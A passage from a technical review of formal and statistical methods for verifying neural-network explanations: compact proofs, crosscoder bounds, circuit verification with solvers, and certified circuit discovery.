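Multiplying out the matrices shows how the errors actually combine, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small, and that the problem will get worse with more layers. If so, better explanations of the main mechanism would not be enough to tighten the bound, because the looseness comes from the unexplained part of the model.

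### Modular addition and group operations

Later compact proofs dealt with feed-forward computations in models where attention is constant or absent. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They fixed the attention weights on the two numbers at one half each, so the QK circuit has no effect.

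The model represents numbers as angles. For each of a few frequencies $k$, the feed-forward layer receives the sine and cosine of $k(a+b)/2$ and has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi_i$ and contributes one rectangle to a numerical approximation of the integral. The slope of the relevant function never exceeds 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles are enough to bound the error for all inputs. Computing this bound takes time linear in the number of parameters.

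For the model examined most closely, the guaranteed bound on the relative error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% still supports the explanation, but it covers only part of the feed-forward layer's output and does not guarantee the model's accuracy. The bound is loose because it treats every rectangle's error as harmful, although errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel.

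Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain accuracy bounds, for networks with one hidden layer and no attention. The networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of applying both in turn. The proof works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry of this network, a single run gives its margin for all 14,400 input pairs.
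2. It bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones on each pair.
3. It counts the pairs where the margin is larger than this difference. On these pairs, the real network must give the right answer.

The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, but for about half of them it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks turned out not to follow the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same task gave a vacuous bound for every network.

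Interventions had not exposed the weakness of the earlier explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not work the way the explanation described, the results still supported it. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is weaker evidence against one because the proof may have been too pessimistic.

### Proofs built from crosscoders

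In all these studies, people worked out a separate proof strategy for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines whether a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The proof compares the model with the crosscoder's reconstruction layer by layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a bound on the distance between the real and reconstructed activations at layer $l$. If the layer's function has Lipschitz constant $K_l$, then one can take

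$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $\delta_l$ bounds how far the layer, applied to the previous reconstruction, lands from the next one. Errors multiply here too. With a Lipschitz constant of 3, an error of 0.01 grows to as much as 0.81 after four layers. The main derivation leaves out the exchange of information between positions, so it does not deal with attention.

Part of $\delta_l$ comes from interactions between features. Suppose two features contribute 2 and −1.5 to the input of a ReLU neuron. Together they produce an output of 0.5, but the larger feature alone would produce 2. Since a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, the error from ignoring the smaller feature is at most 1.5. The study uses this bound, scaled by the neuron's output weights, to measure how strongly two features interact.

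The study proves that a crosscoder can in principle yield a valid bound on a model's loss. With current crosscoders, the bound is informative for a single feed-forward layer but vacuous for a whole model. The study's other results are measurements. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a penalty on interactions when training the crosscoder raised this share to 60%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

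In the middle layer, the study then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token. With one penalty setting, this retained 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse. These tests used a sample of 10,000 tokens, so the results are not guaranteed to hold for other text.

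### Estimating typical behaviour

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates, which are made by assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason why they are not. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had asked in 2022 whether there is a general method for making such estimates. For the 1,024 errors above, a heuristic estimate would be about 0.32, compared with the worst-case bound of 10.24.

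The estimate is no longer a certificate, because the errors could still total 10.24 if training or an attacker had aligned them, and the calculation would not detect this. A heuristic estimate also lacks the known chance of error that sampling provides, because it relies on an assumption about the weights that may be false for a given model.

The most developed result so far is for untrained feed-forward networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running it on any input. For one ReLU unit whose input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a textbook calculation gives an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. For deeper networks, they carry the means, the covariances and, if needed, higher-order corrections from layer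 to layer.

On networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method had much less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation: about 1,000 times less with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was especially large for rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would almost always include no such event.

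Wu and colleagues prove that the squared error is small on average over randomly drawn weights, for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The proof does not bound the error for any one network, and the networks contain no attention. Trained weights are also far from random. For example, a single term dominates the QK table. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part, but have not yet developed a method for this.

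## Can a circuit containing attention be formally checked?

A compact proof bounds how often a whole model is right. Researchers use circuits to make a different claim, that certain components produce a behaviour, and they have formalised it in three ways. The first requires the circuit to give the same output as the model, the second requires it to do what a symbolic description such as a program specifies, and the third requires the discovery procedure to return the same circuit when its data change slightly. None of these implies the others. For example, a circuit can follow a program exactly and still give different outputs from the model it came from, and a procedure can return the same wrong circuit every time.

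### Checking the circuit against the model

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier built for ordinary networks to check that a circuit agrees with the full model. They combine the model and a copy of it into one network. In the copy, fixed values replace the components outside the circuit. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs over a continuous region of inputs. In the classification experiments, it bounds only the difference in the correct class's logit. The other logits may differ by more, so the certificate does not guarantee that the circuit and the model predict the same label.

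The result also depends on the replacement values. A second specification therefore keeps the input $x$ fixed and lets the replacement values vary. Write $h(z)$ for the values that the omitted components take when the full model runs on another input $z$. The circuit must then satisfy

$$\|f_C(x \mid h(z)) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit, $f_G$ the full model and $\mathcal{Z}$ a continuous region. This is resample ablation with a proof in place of a sample.

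To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full model and consider its components one at a time. They remove a component only if the verifier proves that agreement still holds without it, so every circuit they return is robust by construction. The table compares these circuits with those the same search finds when it tests agreement only on sampled inputs. Both versions of the search set omitted components to zero.

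| Task | Components in model | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Robust circuits, sampling | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The proven circuits are only slightly larger, but they take minutes to find instead of less than a second. The comparison somewhat favors the proofs, because the sampling search tested each removal on only three images. A search that also tried perturbed copies of those images might have found more robust circuits. When the replacement values could vary, 38% to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation were robust.

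None of the four models contains attention. One is fully connected, two are convolutional, and one is a small residual network. The definitions allow attention heads as components, but removing a component requires a proof about the whole model and its copy. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers, so a search that treats each as a component would need 156 such proofs, and no verifier has yet completed one for the full model.

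### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that explains a behaviour, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that combines the outputs of six components using exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$), which gives 1 when an odd number of those outputs are 1. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ outputs 0. The repeated outputs cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

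| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks agreement | all six |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no circuit with fewer components agrees | $v_1$ |

A search that tests one removal at a time can stop at $v_1, v_2, v_3$ even though $v_1$ alone is enough. The search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks agreement. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding components never breaks agreement when both the inputs and the replacement values vary. One condition is that if different inputs produce certain activations in different components, some single input must produce all of those activations together. A trained network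 will rarely meet this condition exactly, because its early activations determine its later ones.

### Checking a small circuit against a program

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a preprint, compares circuits with short reference programs. The tasks are to close a quotation with the right type of quotation mark and to close a bracket with the right type of bracket. Only the two candidate tokens count, so the circuit's answer is whichever of them has the larger logit, even if a third token scores higher. Somani checks four properties:

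- The circuit gives the same answer as the program on every input in a stated list.
- Its answer does not change between inputs that differ only in irrelevant content.
- Every connection matters, meaning that removing it changes the answer for at least one input.
- The answer stays the same when each entry of the final residual-stream vector moves by up to $\epsilon$.

The first model has about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. An SMT solver proved all four properties for a quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six. Running each circuit on all 128 inputs would be enough to check the first property. The solver is more useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many perturbations.

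This model used a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation. When Somani retrained the same design, the verifier could not decide robustness for half the inputs, because their perturbation regions crossed from one linear piece into another. A model without normalisation had no such cases.

### Rebuilding a model the size of GPT-2

For a larger model, Somani changed the network in four steps:

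1. Train a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax instead of the softmax, and a leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant) in the feed-forward layers.
2. Remove the division that depends on the input from all 25 layer normalisations during 5,000 further training steps. The remaining linear maps merge into the neighbouring weights.
3. Replace selected heads' queries and keys with programs that choose positions from the tokens and their order. The heads keep their value and output matrices.
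4. Freeze every other parameter and train only those value and output matrices.

The third step removes the query-key products. Sparsemax leaves these in place, and they are nonlinear when the tokens vary. Once the prompt is fixed, a program head's weights are constants and its output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. In the small model, removing normalisation cut the number of logical statements per connection from about 113,000 to 66,000, and the circuit with program heads needed about 31,000.

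The final check handles one prompt at a time. The verifier finds the sign of each leaky ReLU's input and then computes the exact logits as fractions. It checked all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds, whereas an earlier encoding took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt. For a known prompt, however, a query-key product is just a number, so exact arithmetic could in principle evaluate a sparsemax head too. Removing the products matters most for proofs that cover many inputs at once.

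The verified circuit closes quotations. It runs from the token vectors through the first feed-forward layer to one program head in a later layer, and from there to the logits. On all 1,280 prompts, it gives the same answer as the reference program. Cutting any of its three connections changes the answer on all 640 prompts with one type of quotation mark.

For robustness, Somani computes the exact radius for each prompt:

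$$\rho = \frac{m}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}$$

Here $m$ is the margin between the right token $y$ and the other candidate $t$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the vectors that turn the final residual stream into their logits. The smallest radius is 0.01515. The formula is simple because the perturbation comes after the last attention head and no normalisation follows. This also means that the only part of the proof that covers infinitely many cases doesn't involve attention.

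### Why the bracket circuit kept all 144 heads

Before installing programs, Somani looked for small circuits among the model's own heads and tested each one on prompts that had not been used to select it. Two bracket circuits got 247 and 255 out of 256 prompts right. A third got all 512 new prompts right, but it had 340 connections and included every head in the model. A quote circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt out of 512.

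Both tasks require the same algorithm, finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so Somani attributes the difference to how the trained model spreads the two computations over its components. The bracket task may not need every head, because the third search did not rule out a smaller exact circuit. It ranked circuits first by their smallest margin and then by size, which favours large circuits.

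### What the rebuilding costs and what the proof covers

The table gives the loss on web text at each stage, with perplexity calculated from it or the reverse.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design | 3.134 | 23.0 |
| Sparsemax and leaky ReLU | 3.197 | 24.5 |
| Normalisation removed | 3.206 | 24.7 |
| Program heads installed and trained | 3.241 | 25.6 |

Removing normalisation raised the loss by only 0.0087, but the model also received 5,000 extra training steps, which may hide part of the increase. Overall, perplexity rose by about 11%. Somani did not test the final model on a broad set of tasks, so other abilities may have worsened more or less than this.

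In return, the developer can use exact arithmetic to establish how part of the model behaves on the listed prompts. The list includes the prompts that Somani used to choose the programs and train the heads, so the result does not show how that part behaves on new prompts. A solver also found an input outside the list for which the claim about its behaviour is false.

The proof covers the circuit running alone, with everything else set to zero. In Somani's tests, the full rebuilt model also answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, but it hardly depends on the circuit. With both of the heads that Somani had replaced with programs removed, it still answered 1,256 correctly. Removing the original heads before the replacement gave the same result, so the model's backup route to the answers came from its original training. The later training could not add a new backup route because the other parameters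 were frozen, which kept the network outside the program heads exactly the same.

As with other modified models, the proof does not carry over to the original GPT-2. Transferring the result would require showing that the two models' logits differ by less than the certified margin. For listed prompts, running both models is enough. For a continuous region, this is the side-by-side problem that Hadad and colleagues pose, and the proof would again have to handle the softmax and query-key products that the rebuilding removed.

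Somani also tried leaving the circuit unchanged and training a small ReLU network to imitate it. A solver then compared a proposed program with the imitation. For a quotation task, the program agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input on which the program chose the wrong quotation mark. Such a check can refute an explanation that passes ordinary tests. A successful proof covers only the imitation, so it applies to the circuit only where the two agree.

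### Validating an explanation statistically

Another way to leave the model unchanged is to accept statistical evidence. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires an explanation to be a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the model. The researcher must also supply functions that translate activations into the program's symbols and back.

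They then run four tests. Two compare the program's symbols with the model's activations, one checking each step separately and the other checking all steps up to that point. The other two put the program's results back into the model, again for one step or for all steps so far, and check whether the final answer changes. The cumulative tests are needed because errors can add up. Twelve steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on 12%.

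Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause joins two variables or their negations with "or", as in $(x_0 \lor \neg x_1)$. The model has one attention head in the first layer and four in the second, and is 99.76% accurate.

According to the explanation, attention in the first block brings together the two halves of each clause. In the second block, 34 neurons in the feed-forward layer test different assignments of true and false to the variables, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways, with decision trees and with simpler lists of the assignments that activate them. The table gives 95% confidence upper limits on the error rates of the cumulative tests.

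| Step of the explanation | Symbols differ from activations | Final answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Testing assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Testing assignments, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple lists predict the neurons less accurately but preserve the final answer better, so a test of outputs alone would have ranked the less accurate account of the model's internal states higher.

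The results also depend on the translation functions. When Palumbo and colleagues put the neurons' symbols back into the model, they set every active neuron to 2, although the threshold for being active was 0.5. Without this amplification, up to 25% of answers changed for the decision trees and 13.5% for the lists. In a second case study, on modular addition, the error rate for one step was either below 0.04% or 100%, depending on how they grouped continuous values into symbols.

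These figures apply to randomly generated formulas and are not proofs about the network. Palumbo and colleagues did use an SMT solver to label the formulas in their dataset and to check whether the neuron descriptions, taken together, would judge every formula correctly. This check tests the explanation's logic, not whether the explanation matches the network's weights.

### Proofs about programs for inputs of any length

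If the symbolic description is a program, a solver can prove facts about it for inputs of any length. Jiang, Hague and colleagues do this for C-RASP, a counting language related to softmax transformers, in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026). A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that satisfy given conditions and compares the counts. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, it counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts a sequence if the closing count never exceeds the opening count and the two are equal at the end.

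Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for programs that process streams of data, and pass them to an existing verifier called Kind 2. Kind 2 can prove that two programs accept the same sequences, or that one accepts only sequences the other accepts. If the claim is false, it can return a counterexample. Because the general problem is undecidable, the verifier cannot settle every case.

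They tested the method on 18 simple languages, with programs of roughly 3 to 20 short rules and a limit of 300 seconds. A search proposed a program, and the verifier compared it with a reference program and sent any counterexample back to the search. In one test, the search had to find a smaller program equivalent to the reference, and it succeeded for 15 languages. In another, it had to find a program that fit labelled examples and accepted only sequences that the reference allows, and it succeeded for 11.

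An equivalence proof shows that a circuit is correct only if the reference program is correct. As printed, the reference for "contains at least one *a*" counts the letter *b*, which may just be a mistake in the listing.

The programs come from examples and not from a trained transformer's weights, so the proofs do not describe any particular transformer. For example, the search found a program for the language of sequences without the letter *b* that was right on every test example. A transformer trained on the same language was 97.9% accurate on sequences of up to 50 symbols and 84.7% on sequences of 101 to 150.

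### Certifying the discovery procedure

Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples of the behaviour, and changing a few examples can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this instability by resampling. The procedure deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. In the default setting for images, it includes a component only if it establishes, with 99.9% confidence, that the method would select the component in more than 95% of such runs. It certifies components as outside the circuit by the same standard. The remaining components are left undecided and, in practice, are also excluded.

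For deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the guarantee covers up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or replaced examples. If two datasets differ in $r$ examples, random deletion removes all of these with probability $p^r$, and what is left is then identical. The share of runs that select a component can therefore differ by at most $1 - p^r$ between the datasets. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p^r$ is at least $1.5 - \tau$. The default values are $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which give $r = 1$. With larger datasets, Anani and colleagues reach radii of up to 59.

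Their theorem claims slightly more than this, that the decision at the threshold $\tau$ also stays the same, but a simple case contradicts it. Suppose a discovery method selects a component unless one particular example is present. Without that example, every run selects the component. If someone adds the example, random deletion removes it in 60% of runs, so only 60% of runs select the component. This is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure would now leave the component out. The formula guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same, and the published circuit may still change.

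The method treats the model as a black box, so attention causes no difficulty. On three language tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones, with 38% to 75% fewer connections. Even with the extra runs, the whole process took only about 2.4 times as long, because the procedure reuses intermediate results.

A stable circuit can still be wrong. A discovery method that ignored its data and always returned the same components would pass with a perfect score. If every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, deleting photographs at random will not show whether the circuit detects the crocodile or the water. Anani and colleagues warn against reading a certified circuit as a complete account of the model.

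Their accuracy figures for images should be read with similar care. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A gap this large means the circuits are not reproducing the model's behaviour. The test also runs each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.
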